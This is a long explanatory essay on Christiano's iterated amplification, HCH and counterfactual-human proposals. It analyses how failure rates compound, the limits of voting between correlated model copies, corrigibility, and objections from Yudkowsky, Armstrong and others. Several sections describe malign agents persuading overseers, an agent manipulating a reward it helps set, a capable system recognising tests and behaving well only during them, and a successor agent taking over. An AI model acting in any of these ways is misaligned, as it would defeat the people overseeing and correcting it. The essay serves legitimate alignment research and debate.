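# Whether repeated amplification keeps an AI oracle benign, and what this means for counterfactual-human proposals

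## Amplification, benign systems and counterfactual humans

An amplification-based oracle is a question-answering AI that developers train to match a person who can consult earlier versions of the same AI. They repeat the training in rounds, and each round should make the system more capable. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed this scheme from 2016 onwards and called it iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). It is meant to address a problem with supervision. People train AI systems largely by demonstrating good answers or rating the systems' answers, and both methods stop working once the questions are too hard for those people.

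Whether such an oracle stays benign over repeated rounds of amplification is an open question. Benign means, roughly, that the system never optimises for something its users do not want. Several other proposals for safe AI also depend on the answer, because they rely on what a person would say in a situation that never happens, usually with help from an amplified AI or many copies of that person.

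### One round of amplification and distillation

Nobody knows how to write down the full behaviour they want from a powerful AI. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2019) argues that the obvious shortcuts are inadequate. A system that imitates people will not improve on human abilities, and one that does whatever looks good to people will not improve on human judgment. A simple goal, such as keeping a bridge from falling down, leaves out most of what people care about. He proposes instead defining a step that turns one system into a better one, and repeating it.

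In his example, an agent, A, does not know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person, H, has twenty seconds to find out and may ask A questions. She asks how to measure solubility in water, and A replies that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She asks how much table salt will dissolve in a litre, and A says 360 grams. She asks the same about sugar, and A says 2 kilograms. She concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt. Together they answered a question that A could not answer alone, because A could supply the facts but could not combine them.

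Amplification builds a slower, more capable system, usually written Hᴬ, out of a person H who may consult an agent A many times. Christiano imagines an agent that runs in one second and an amplified system that may take a day and use any number of copies of the agent. The process can start from an agent that outputs nothing, in which case the first amplified system is a person working unaided.

Hᴬ is too slow and expensive to be of much use as a product, so the developers use distillation, which means training a fast agent to reproduce the slow system's answers or to give answers that the slow system approves of. The overseer is the person or amplified system whose answers or ratings train the next agent. In the first round, H alone trains an agent, A, which is weaker than H but much faster. H then gets, say, an hour per question and consults A thousands of times in that hour; this is Hᴬ.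 The developers train a second agent, A⁺, with Hᴬ as its overseer. If the training works, A⁺ answers the salt question at once, without anyone breaking it up. In the next round, H consults A⁺ instead of A.

Amplification, the first half of a round, could fail if many harmless consultations add up to something harmful. Distillation, the second half, could fail if the new agent matches its overseer on the training questions but behaves differently on others. Christiano argues by induction that neither happens: if the system is benign at one round, it is benign at the next.

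### Benign, competent, aligned, corrigible

Christiano writes in *Corrigibility* (2017) that "a benign agent optimizes in accordance with our preferences." He uses "malign" to mean actively optimising for something bad. Under these definitions, a benign system can still allow harm. In a discussion of the idea, he remarked that a window is benign but will not protect you from inputs that drive you crazy. Similarly, an oracle that faithfully passes on a persuasive falsehood somebody else planted in its sources misleads the reader without aiming at anything bad.

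A benign system is best understood as one that does not optimise for anything the user does not want. This negative definition is safer than a positive one because a window is benign but optimises for nothing. An agent that outputs nothing is also benign by this standard, though it is useless. Christiano accepts that a benign AI might still cause a catastrophe through incompetence. So if an amplified system gets the solubility of sugar wrong, the error alone does not show whether the system is malign. A run of correct answers does not show this either, since a malign system could have reasons to be right most of the time.

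Christiano uses "aligned" more narrowly than much of the field does. In his sense, an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant who buys apples because he believes his employer likes them is aligned even if she would have preferred oranges. Because the word describes a motive, a window can be benign but not aligned. An aligned assistant may still build an unaligned AI by mistake while trying to build an aligned one. This matters a great deal for a scheme that runs in rounds, because an overseer's good intentions do not guarantee good intentions in the agent it trains.

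A corrigible system is disposed to keep its users informed, in control and able to correct it. For Christiano, this includes helping people work out whether they built the right AI, avoiding unpleasant surprises, helping them clarify their preferences and leaving them in effective control of their resources. "Corrigible" also had an earlier, overlapping use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety work, reported the researcher Benja Fallenstein's explanation that the first highly capable systems should recognise their own goals as works in progress and help programmers find and fix errors.

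Christiano ties corrigibility to what users want here and now. A corrigible machine turns off when its overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to, not because of a delicate balance of incentives. He contrasts this with a machine that shares its overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. If its version of those values is slightly off, machine and overseer become adversaries. In the same post he concedes that where he had argued for keeping systems benign, he should have argued for keeping them corrigible, since a corrigible system would help repair its own defects. He gave about 50–50 odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that is useful in the analysis.

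### HCH

If distillation lost nothing and the rounds continued forever, the result would be HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018; first published in January 2016) describes Hugh, who has a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answers he would give if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Nobody could run this, because the number of copies grows exponentially with each level, but the definition is short and involves only the behaviour of one human. It works only if the questions get smaller at each level. The forum user Vaniver pointed out under the post that if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and no work gets done. Christiano agreed with another commenter that unless the questions shrink in this way, more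 than one system fits the definition, and that it would take work to rule out the bad ones.

Nobody knows how capable HCH would be, which is a separate question from whether it is benign. Christiano gives a hard case in which H is a person who works for one day and has never encountered calculus, and the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps no copy could come to understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread over many copies who somehow still write correct sentences about it. In the comments on the HCH post, he was asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and could ask the level below ten questions. He guessed that going from no calculus to general relativity was in the right range, at least if the copies could refer one another to particular copies, and added that most people were less optimistic. He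 was not claiming that this would be efficient, since a full tree of that size comes to about 1.1 billion working days, or some three million years of one person's labour.

### Counterfactual humans

A counterfactual human is a person whose answer someone predicts or defines for a situation that does not occur. For example, a customer without a receipt asks a shop assistant for a refund while the owner is on a plane. The assistant thinks the owner would say yes if she were asked by phone, and pays the refund. The counterfactual human is the owner answering that call.

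The assistant predicted the owner's answer. He may be wrong, and she can tell him so when she lands. AI designers can likewise train a machine to predict what a person would reply, and some designs score the prediction only in episodes where nobody reads it. Christiano describes a version of HCH that works by prediction. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He warns against confusing this with P's prediction of HCH, which would require P to guess the output of the whole infinite tree. In HCHᴾ, P only ever has to predict one person who can consult some of P's earlier predictions. HCHᴾ will generally predict less well, but it is easier to implement.

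The owner could also have used the imaginary call to define a goal. Before leaving, she might have told the assistant to run the shop as she would direct if he could reach her. Her hypothetical answers would then determine what counts as running the shop well, even in cases she had never considered. Some alignment proposals likewise use a person's hypothetical answers to define an AI's goal. In 2016, Christiano thought HCH was the best available way to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he admitted it had plenty of problems.

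Counterfactual-human proposals are alignment proposals in which the AI's output or its goal depends on a counterfactual human's answers. All of them are limited by what that human can answer well. The shop owner can easily answer questions about refunds, but if the question is whether a new drug will damage the liver after ten years, her hypothetical answer is no better than her actual one. Designers therefore imagine that the person has far more time, many copies of herself to work with, or an AI to consult, which reintroduces amplification.

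From then on, the person's answer is only as trustworthy as the system that helped her reach it. If the AI in the hypothetical is malign and persuades her, an oracle could predict her reply with perfect accuracy and still give its users the malign system's message in her words. An AI that takes her reply as its goal would pursue whatever she had been persuaded to say. Her good faith does not remove the risk, though her caution might reduce it. Christiano describes a trade-off in which a more guarded human makes the whole system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests. For him, the question was whether a prudent person could make the system capable and still have it reflect her interests.

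### The idea in 2025 and 2026

Some of this vocabulary is still used on the forums where it began. LessWrong posts from 2026 that link to *Corrigibility* include one from March addressed to "IDA skeptics" and one from June titled *Against Corrigibility*. AI laboratories more often speak of "scalable oversight" or "amplified oversight", meaning methods for supervising a system whose work people cannot check unaided. Iterated amplification is one of several such methods.

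Some of these ideas survive in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Its goal is for human feedback on an AI's output to be as good as it would be if the human understood all of the system's reasons for producing it and could reflect on the decision without limit. Nobody is in that position, so a counterfactual human sets the standard. To get closer to it, Shah and colleagues want to use AI to reveal the system's reasons. In one of their examples, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a legal contract of several thousand pages, but if a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly judge whether the flaw is real.

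Shah and colleagues only briefly describe iterated amplification, which builds up a training signal for hard problems from the answers to easier subquestions. They plan to put most of their effort into debate, in which two copies of an AI compete to expose flaws in each other's answers before a human judge. Both methods are meant to reduce questions that are too hard to supervise to ones that people are assumed to be able to supervise. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions.

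Shah and colleagues' terms correspond only roughly to Christiano's. They define misalignment as harm that an AI knowingly causes against its developer's intent, and a mistake as harm that it causes without knowing. This is close to the distinction between malign and incompetent, but they extend "knowingly" to include biases that a model has merely absorbed in training, and they judge the model against the developer's intent rather than the user's wishes. They use amplified oversight only to catch faults in the training signal. For a model that receives a good signal and still learns the wrong goal, they turn to other methods, such as training on a wider range of cases. In case all of the training fails, they would restrict the finished model's access, much as a company does with an employee it cannot trust, and monitor it constantly.

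## The argument that every round stays benign

In 2017, Christiano argued by induction that a system that starts out benign stays benign through every round. His argument was for model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from trial and reward without building an explicit model of the world to plan with.

### The induction and its premises

Christiano starts by assuming that a human, H, is benign. In the distillation half of each round, developers use the overseer's judgments to learn a reward function, which scores behaviour as she would, and train the agent, A, on it. Christiano claims that if the overseer is benign and the training method works, A is benign. For the amplification half, he claims that if A is benign and the method of consultation works, Hᴬ is benign.

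| Step | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| H starts the chain | H is benign under the conditions in which she works |
| A benign overseer trains an agent | The learned reward matches the overseer's judgment, and the agent stays benign on inputs unlike those in its training |
| H consults the benign agent | The combination acquires no aims of its own |
| The steps repeat | Both claims hold at every level of capability, and small chances of failure do not build up |

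The overseer's one advantage in training is that she always judges an agent weaker than herself. A can do a task only if H can do it and the learning algorithm can learn it. The extra ability comes entirely from amplification. But her advantage does not help on inputs that did not appear in training. Christiano allows the agent to become incompetent on those inputs, as long as it does not become malign, and he considered preventing malign behavior there the largest technical uncertainty in the scheme. Whether benign parts always make a benign whole, as the third row requires, is a separate dispute.

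He had not formalised either claim, was unsure that anyone could do so completely, and did not present the argument as a proof. He thought the strategy had perhaps as high as a 50% chance of eventually producing benign agents as capable as the best of their kind, and he expected systems that plan extensively to be an obstacle. He also pointed out a gap in the induction. A real agent will be benign only with high probability, and the probability of error may grow exponentially from round to round.

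### How a small failure rate grows

As an invented example of how fast this could happen, suppose H consults the agent N = 1,000 times per question. Each reply is malign with probability ε, the failure rate, and a single malign reply can spoil H's final answer. The chance that Hᴬ fails is then at most Nε. If the next agent copies its overseer's failures, it starts the next round with a failure rate up to 1,000 times higher.

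An initial failure rate of 10⁻⁷ becomes 10⁻⁴ after one round and 10⁻¹ after two. The third round gives a bound of 100, which is uninformative because no probability is greater than 1. If the consultations fail independently, a thousand of them with a 10% failure rate are practically certain to include a malign one.

If H checks replies against one another so that only one malign reply in a hundred does any damage, the bound grows tenfold per round instead of a thousandfold, and takes seven rounds to reach 1. The growth also depends on whether failures cluster. Christiano models an unreliable agent as a lottery that yields a wholly benign agent with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. If H draws one agent and consults it a thousand times, Hᴬ still fails with probability ε. The thousandfold growth comes from drawing a new agent for each consultation.

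The training method matters too. An agent that imitates its overseer will also imitate her failures, but one that learns from her ratings may not. Christiano points out that an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the reward by only about 0.01, so an agent that maximizes reward will still avoid very bad actions. In the ideal case, random bad ratings average out as long as they are a minority. Each agent would then start with only the error from its own training, and with 1,000 consultations, an error rate of up to about one in 2,000 would be tolerable. But bad ratings don't average out if the overseer fails on the same questions every time. Real training is also imprecise, and Christiano warns that amplification could make the remaining error too large.

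### Voting between copies

Engineers working with unreliable parts often run a computation three times and take the majority answer. If each run fails independently with a small probability p, the majority fails with probability about 3p², because at least two runs must fail. In 2016 Christiano proposed a similar method for amplification, called reliability amplification. It aims to turn a system that usually works into one of similar ability that fails much less often.

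In the example, one amplified system fails with a probability of up to Nε, so a majority of three independent ones fails with a probability of about 3(Nε)². If ε is 10⁻⁷, the round lowers the failure rate to 3 × 10⁻⁸. If ε is 10⁻⁶, the rate rises to 3 × 10⁻⁶, then to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, then to about 0.2%, and in the fourth round the formula no longer gives a meaningful answer. The failure rate falls only if ε is below 1/(3N²), or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, because voting then removes more error than consultation adds.

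Distillation is imperfect, so each round also adds some training error, η. The failure rate after a round is then 3(Nε)² + η. The rate can settle only if η is at most 1/(12N²), about 8 × 10⁻⁸. With an η of 5 × 10⁻⁸, for example, it settles near 6 × 10⁻⁸ if it starts below about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷.

Checking that an agent meets this standard would be very hard. To be 95% confident that the training error is below one in twelve million, testers would need about 36 million consultations without a failure, and they would have to be able to recognise a malign reply. The requirement is looser for other designs. Using five voters instead of three raises the limit on ε to about 10⁻⁵, ignoring training error. With three voters but only ten consultations per question, the limit is one in 300, though each round would then presumably add less capability.

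Voting also reduces capability, because the copies spend time arguing about proposals that they could have spent on the question. Christiano's condition for success is that amplification adds more ability than the voting needed to offset its failures takes away. If a round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by 1,000 and a round of voting divides it by 10, amplification has to add more ability than three rounds of voting remove. He thought it quite plausible that some procedure would satisfy the condition, "but definitely not a sure thing."

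### Copies that fail together

The voting calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose a share c of the failures affects every copy at once. Voting cannot remove these failures, so the failure rate after voting is at least c × Nε. This bound is lower than the original ε only if c is below 1/N, which is 0.1% in the example. If one failure in 500 is common to all copies, the failure rate at least doubles every round, however many copies vote.

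Copies of one model are unlikely to meet this condition. They share weights and training data, and differ only in the randomness of their text generation and in what they happen to read. When a commenter objected that combining three identical agents doesn't help, Christiano accepted that the method needs independence. He was assuming that the agents are drawn at random from many possible agents, most of which are benign on every input. Voting would not fix a fault that a particular input triggers in every copy.

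Even different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

Related models make this worse. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested seventeen models that answer questions about images, five of them from one family. On 2.5% of the questions in one benchmark, the models' vote was always wrong although the best model was right 79% of the time, because related models with the same error outvoted it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models' errors overlapped more when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were individually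 more accurate. The link with accuracy is a concern for amplification, which is supposed to make each agent more accurate than the last.

Adding more voters does not solve the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, in one statistical model of correlated voters, the error rate of a majority vote cannot fall below a certain floor, however many voters there are. If each voter is wrong 10% of the time and the hidden scores that determine their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the floor is about 3.5%. If the correlation is perfect, the majority is wrong as often as a single voter.

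However, copies of one model clearly do make some independent mistakes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) discusses a well-known result in which researchers sampled several answers from one model and took the majority, which raised its score on a set of school maths problems by 17.9 points. But the same paper cites evidence that voting helps less as a model gets better through repeated self-training, and a large gain on maths problems falls far short of showing that fewer than one failure in a thousand is shared. These studies also count ordinary mistakes, not malign failures. Malign failures could be more scattered, or copies with the same bad aim could cooperate, which would make c larger.

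### Voting on long answers

A majority vote is easy to take on yes-or-no answers, but if three copies each write a ten-page plan, no two plans will match. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds voting useful mainly for classification, where the possible outputs form a fixed list. In Christiano's example, an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies that chose good answers cannot recognise each other's answers as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%.

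Christiano's solution is to have three copies of the agent discuss the question. Each proposes an action, then approves as many of the proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. Two malign copies would win the vote, but it is rare for two to be malign at once. If only one is malign, the vote reduces the failure rate as long as the two benign copies are somewhat better than chance at recognising a good proposal. This is a smaller gain than a clean majority vote provides, and Christiano expected that in practice each vote would divide the failure rate by some constant instead of squaring it.

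The method also needs agents of roughly equal ability. The chance that at least one of three agents is malign is about 3ε, compared with ε for a single agent. If the malign agent is much cleverer than the others, it may persuade them to make a bad choice or sway the choice between their two proposals in a way they cannot detect. The vote could then make the system less safe.

Tasks with many steps are even harder. Three agents may each start with a different long-term plan, and choosing one agent's first move commits the group to a plan that only that agent understands. If that agent later fails, the others cannot take over. Christiano answered that the agents would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue, which is much harder than counting votes.

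### Whether corrigible systems repair themselves

In the argument so far, a failure in one round stays in the chain unless a vote removes it. Christiano is optimistic because later systems might repair it. In *Corrigibility* he observes that agents generally prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so a distorted version of the overseer's wishes would tend to persist or get worse. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like the next version to match them more closely.

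He calls the designs for which this works a broad "basin of attraction", meaning a set of starting points from which a system moves towards the same end state. He compares a system inside the basin to a person walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble does not matter, rather than on a balance beam. In amplification, the combined system's values might drift, but the system would keep correcting the drift unless it became large enough to destroy corrigibility.

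In a simple model, the share of systems that are sound depends heavily on the repair rate. Suppose each round corrupts a sound system with probability f and repairs a corrupted one with probability r. In the long run, the share of sound systems is r/(r + f), or about 95% if f is 0.01 and r is 0.2. If r is zero, the share eventually falls to zero, but with the same f about 90% of systems would still be sound after ten rounds. Even if every corrupted system recovered in the next round, about 1% would be corrupted at any time with f at 0.01, and more if corruption were more frequent.

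The repair rate r may be high for an agent that has misunderstood some of the overseer's wishes but still wants her to correct it. It could be close to zero for a malign agent, which has a reason to prevent repair, so a single value of r hides an important difference. Christiano's claim is about the first kind of agent. He accepts that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the ravine, and he hopes developers can design agents for which those changes are unlikely. He also accepts that corrigibility learned in training can fail on unfamiliar inputs, so self-repair does not replace robustness.

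*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that repair will stop too early. It compares developers to a builder who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder can fix the leaks and poor handling found on the lake. After that the tests find nothing more, although the ship may still break in a storm. For an AI, the storm is the situation it faces after running many large research projects and helping to redesign itself. Developers can train away any bad behaviour they see, but this may only teach the system to pass their tests. An honest AI could help them look for problems, but it would also be guessing about how it would change.

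In the simple model, r would be high for visible faults and close to zero for the rest. The post concludes that this route to powerful AI is "near guaranteed to fail", which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The estimate comes from imagining how hypothetical designs could go wrong, and the post acknowledges that this could exaggerate the risk. Amplification is also meant to proceed in small steps, so that developers meet new conditions gradually. The post replies that a system at or above the level of a human researcher could recognise a test and behave well during it. If so, small steps would help only while the overseer could still see what was going wrong.

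Even perfect repair moves the system only towards what the overseer wants. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai (2022) points out that the overseer's preferences may themselves be distorted. The overseer may be too certain of their moral views, or prefer advisers who agree with them, and a corrigible AI would serve those preferences faithfully. Dai adds that if humans do tend to correct their own values over time, other approaches that start with imperfect values could benefit too, so corrigibility would lose some of its special appeal. One commenter replied that corrigibility at least reduces the risk of locking in the wrong values. Dai doubted this, because an overseer who is reluctant to change their mind could lock in those values themselves.

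### When one agent helps set its own reward

Training a new agent from scratch in every round need not add much training time. If each agent takes only 20% as long to train as the next, all the earlier ones together add just 25% to the training time of the last. But Christiano thought developers would probably prefer a version with a single agent that they train continuously. In that version, H would consult the current A while rating A's answers, so A would learn from a reward that it helped to set.

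Christiano warned that such a system could settle into a state in which A manipulates the reward and the manipulated reward favours manipulation. As a toy example, suppose each rating is 70% A's advice and 30% H's unaided judgment. While A recommends honest answers, they score 1 and manipulative ones score 0. But if A starts to recommend manipulative answers, they score 0.7 and honest ones score 0.3. Training therefore reinforces whichever state A is already in. It would push A out of the manipulative state only if A's advice counted for less than half of the rating.

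Something similar happens when researchers reward a language model for agreeing with its own majority answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), performance was at first comparable to training with the correct answers, but the models later began to optimise for consistency instead of correctness. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained this way on science questions. Asked how much sugar to dissolve in water, it reached the correct 68.4 grams in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Every sampled answer agreed, so the model got full reward.

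*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) explains this with a proof that, under its assumptions, a majority-vote reward drives a model towards whichever answer it already gives the highest probability, right or wrong. Collapse can also be hard to reverse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports training a small model on multiple-choice questions with a bonus for varied answers. In some settings, a bonus strong enough to prevent collapse was only 50% to 88% as strong as the one predicted to bring a model back from near collapse. With the same bonus, a model could therefore avoid collapse or remain near it, depending on where it started.

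No human rated answers in these experiments, and a model that answers 0 to everything is not deceiving anyone. The experiments are evidence that a reward loop can settle into a bad state without the model planning it. H's judgment could prevent this, but only to the extent that it is independent of A.

Christiano suggested two ways to keep H's judgement independent. H could sometimes rate answers without A's help, or she could consult an older version of A. Current self-training methods use a similar idea. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Co-rewarding, which checks agreement across related questions and uses a teacher model that changes more slowly than the student. In experiments in *Co-rewarding* (2025), three simpler self-rewarding methods collapsed on two maths datasets, while one variant of Co-rewarding stayed stable on one and collapsed on the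 other. Christiano noted that his remedies partly bring back the separate rounds that the single-agent version was meant to avoid. Separate rounds let developers keep each agent only slightly stronger than the last, and he saw no straightforward way to do this with a single agent.

Another approach is to judge a plan before the agent carries it out. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a post from March 2026, takes up a 2018 discussion by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximises a person's future approval has a reason to brainwash her. If the agent instead asks what she thinks of the plan now, she will reject the brainwashing. The post rejects iterated amplification but considers this idea worth saving. But an AI would consider billions of plans, too many for a person to review, so it would need a learned imitation of her. That imitation could be wrong and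 would not understand ideas beyond her knowledge. She could learn more by consulting A, but her present judgment would then protect her only if A had not already begun to manipulate it.

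## Whether a group of well-meaning parts is well-meaning as a whole

Christiano's induction assumes that if H consults benign agents in the right way, the combination is benign. Several researchers have challenged this step with thought experiments in which every member of a system means well but the system still does harm. Christiano answered most of these objections and added one of his own.

### Workers who know only arithmetic

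Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on AI risk, objected to amplification in 2018, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The room gives sensible answers in Chinese, although the man doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that the room doesn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky thinks it can, and he extends the point to values by arguing that if the room orders a meal in Chinese, the man's taste in food has no effect on the order.

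Christiano once described to Yudkowsky an amplified system made of people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody aware of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The workers may all be kind and honest, but their kindness can only guide choices they understand.

In Yudkowsky's example, each worker starts out knowing arithmetic and is clever enough to get as far as algebra in the one day she has. Together the workers have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its error, and this method takes account of how quickly the slope of the error changes in each direction. The Hessian is the table of these rates of change. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, the table has a trillion entries, so the method calculates the necessary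 information without writing the table out. Yudkowsky chose the example because he knew of no everyday comparison that would let somebody without calculus use the method in a design.

Yudkowsky was not sure that one-day workers of slightly below-average intelligence would ever invent the wheel. If they did, he suspected, they would be carrying out, symbol by symbol, the steps of a larger program that understood the method even though they did not. None of them could then tell whether the program was using the method for good or ill. Letting them depart from the rules would not help, since they would not know when to do so.

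In Christiano's view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, meaning that something in the system searches for whatever scores well, and what scores well is not what the user wants. He would build weak agents that contain no such search, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such a search, and repeat. He did not claim that a system is aligned because its parts are, and he agreed that aligned agents can still carry out unaligned optimisation between them. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far people can decompose thinking into pieces that one person can handle. He hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where the two of them expected different results.

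Yudkowsky also asked what would keep the system on course from round to round. Christiano had offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a model. It searches ahead from a position, learns to predict what the search would find, and uses those predictions to search better. But the rules of Go decide who wins, so bad judgments eventually lose games. Yudkowsky imagines a Go network with no such check, which learns only to predict where its own further thinking would lead. Its opinions will converge, whether or not they are good. Amplified people also lack this check. Christiano accepted that amplification cannot do better than letting the human think for as long as she likes, but he thinks people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each had little time.

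The bureaucracy example shows that benign parts do not always make a benign whole. It is less convincing as an argument against amplification, because it leaves out most of the cases between one worker who understands everything and thousands who understand nothing. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but engineers can check their own parts against a specification and question colleagues about the rest. However, those engineers trained for years and share a great deal of knowledge. Workers who have one day would find it much harder to notice that a colleague's design had a second purpose.

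### A reward that stops fitting

The workers in the bureaucracy do harm because they do not know what they are doing. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, describes a chain of agents that fails even though each one knows its goal and passes it on faithfully. His post, *ALBA*, is named after an early version of Christiano's scheme.

Suppose a reward r matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in a few strange ones that people thought to test. A human trains the first agent on r, an amplified version of that agent trains the second, and so on. The agents grow more powerful, but their goal stays the same. Eventually one is powerful enough to take over, and the agent that trained it does not object because it has the same goal. The new agent then maximises r by pushing the world into untested circumstances where r no longer matches human happiness. Armstrong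 says that one can place the fault with the last agent, the first agent, or the human.

A commenter on a later post of his gave a similar example with numbers. An AI does not care how much energy it uses, and each round of improvement multiplies its consumption by ten without changing that indifference. It starts at one watt, which is harmless. After ten rounds it uses 10 gigawatts, and after eighteen it would need more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

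Christiano replied that Armstrong's agents were not aligned in the sense he meant, which is trying their best to do what people want on every input. Suppose agent N picks r as the goal for agent N + 1, and people can see that maximising r is worse for them than staying in meaningful control. Then agent N has failed at its job. It might still fail through ignorance or unintended generalisation, but Christiano considers these separate problems to work on one at a time. He adds that an agent can be helpful without a complete account of human values. For example, he does not know what Armstrong really wants, but he could still try to help him get it, even if Armstrong were an alien whose mind worked nothing like Christiano's.

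Another reader expected that, by default, r would conflict with human interests in a way nobody would notice until the consequences arrived, and that these might include changes to what people value.

Amplification is supposed to help with this. As a commenter on *ALBA* pointed out, the overseer in each round is more capable than the unaided human, so her feedback should account for more consequences and handle stranger situations. Her rewards need not settle on Armstrong's r. For example, a person working alone might give full marks to a plan that leaves everyone smiling. If she can ask her assistants a thousand questions about it, she is more likely to find out that it involves putting sedatives in the water supply. The commenter added that each agent pursues only its next reward, so any long-term planning has to come from the overseer's judgment. If that judgment is poor, the agent should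 be incompetent rather than dangerous.

Armstrong answered that this was roughly how he would use the scheme in practice. He objected to the idea that alignment can be held fixed while ability grows. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* makes this objection more exact. Let T[n] be the tasks that agent A[n] attempts and P[n] the set of policies it can choose from. One could plausibly ensure that the next agent, A[n+1], stays aligned as long as it has only the old tasks and policies. But it will attempt T[n+1] using P[n+1], and the guarantee does not extend to those. For example, a spam filter is aligned as long as it cannot influence who sends or receives messages.

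He also doubts that an agent can behave well inside a small task without knowing the larger one. An agent driving someone to an important meeting may have to decide whether to run over a pigeon. That depends on whether the pigeon is one of thousands in an overcrowded city or the last male of its species. If H sends every agent the full context, she gives up the division of labour the scheme relies on. If she writes out every trade-off in advance, she has to solve much of the original problem of specifying human values.

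This objection is weaker than the one about r. An assistant that does not know what a pigeon is worth can stop and ask, as a corrigible one should. Asking takes time, and the assistant has to recognise that the pigeon might matter, but it can do both without a full theory of value.

Later in 2018, Armstrong reported in *Disagreement with Paul* that he and Christiano still disagreed about whether "preserving alignment" is a useful concept. Christiano had confirmed what he means by alignment: an aligned agent takes no unaligned actions and judges the next agent in a way that preserves alignment, including the next agent's own tendency to preserve it. Armstrong accepted that this definition carries through the induction. He found it much less intuitive than the simpler idea that a nice agent can check whether its successor is nice too. For any definition of alignment, he expected one of four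 outcomes, and he thought the first three more likely than the last:

- it does not carry through the induction;
- it already contains everything about human values, so the induction adds nothing;
- it carries through but is too narrow to define a good goal;
- it carries through and gives a good result, but people need only one or two rounds of it.

Rohin Shah replied under the post that the list is natural if each agent maximises a simple goal, but that an agent could instead want to help people, know that it does not know how, and ask them. Such an agent might need many rounds to learn human values well enough to pursue them directly.

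Another commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, worried that an agent would be too weak to assess its more powerful successor. In Christiano's scheme the judge is the amplified system, which is stronger than the agent it trains, so his worry applies mainly to a chain in which single agents check one another. Worley's second point, which is harder to avoid, is that developers need more jumps in ability if they make each one smaller. If each step preserves alignment with a probability of 99.9%, the chance that every step does so is about 90% for a hundred steps and 37% for a thousand.

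Armstrong's example refutes any version of the induction that preserves only good behaviour, but not Christiano's version, which preserves a motive. That motive is hard to verify, because in ordinary circumstances an agent that maximises r does the same things as an agent that is trying to help. Tests in those circumstances therefore cannot show developers which one they have.

### Ideas that spread and programs nobody understands

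If misalignment comes from optimisation pressures, it matters whether such pressures arise among people who never meant to create them. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano wrote that he would expect one such pressure, memetic selection, in a sufficiently large group of people. In memetic selection, the ideas that people repeat spread at the expense of others, whether or not they are true.

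HCH, the idealised tree of humans consulting copies of themselves, is an extremely large group, and it may not be well-meaning as a whole even if each person in it is. Christiano discusses this danger in a follow-up, *Universality and consequentialism within HCH*. Shah, summarising it in the Alignment Newsletter, considers a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people and observes that selection among that many should be much stronger than the evolutionary selection that produced humans. One forum user imagines a worker far down the tree who ignores her question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If her argument is compelling enough, each person above her passes it on.

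A toy model shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose each person receives two messages and passes one up, and one message in a thousand at the bottom is gripping but false. Someone who receives one gripping message and one ordinary one passes on the gripping one with probability q. If p is the share of gripping messages at one level, the share at the next is

p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

With q at 0.9, gripping messages make up about 30% of messages after ten levels and 99% after fifteen. With q at 0.4, their share shrinks by about a fifth per level until they almost disappear. Nobody in either tree is trying to deceive anyone. The result depends on whether people favour the gripping message more than half the time.

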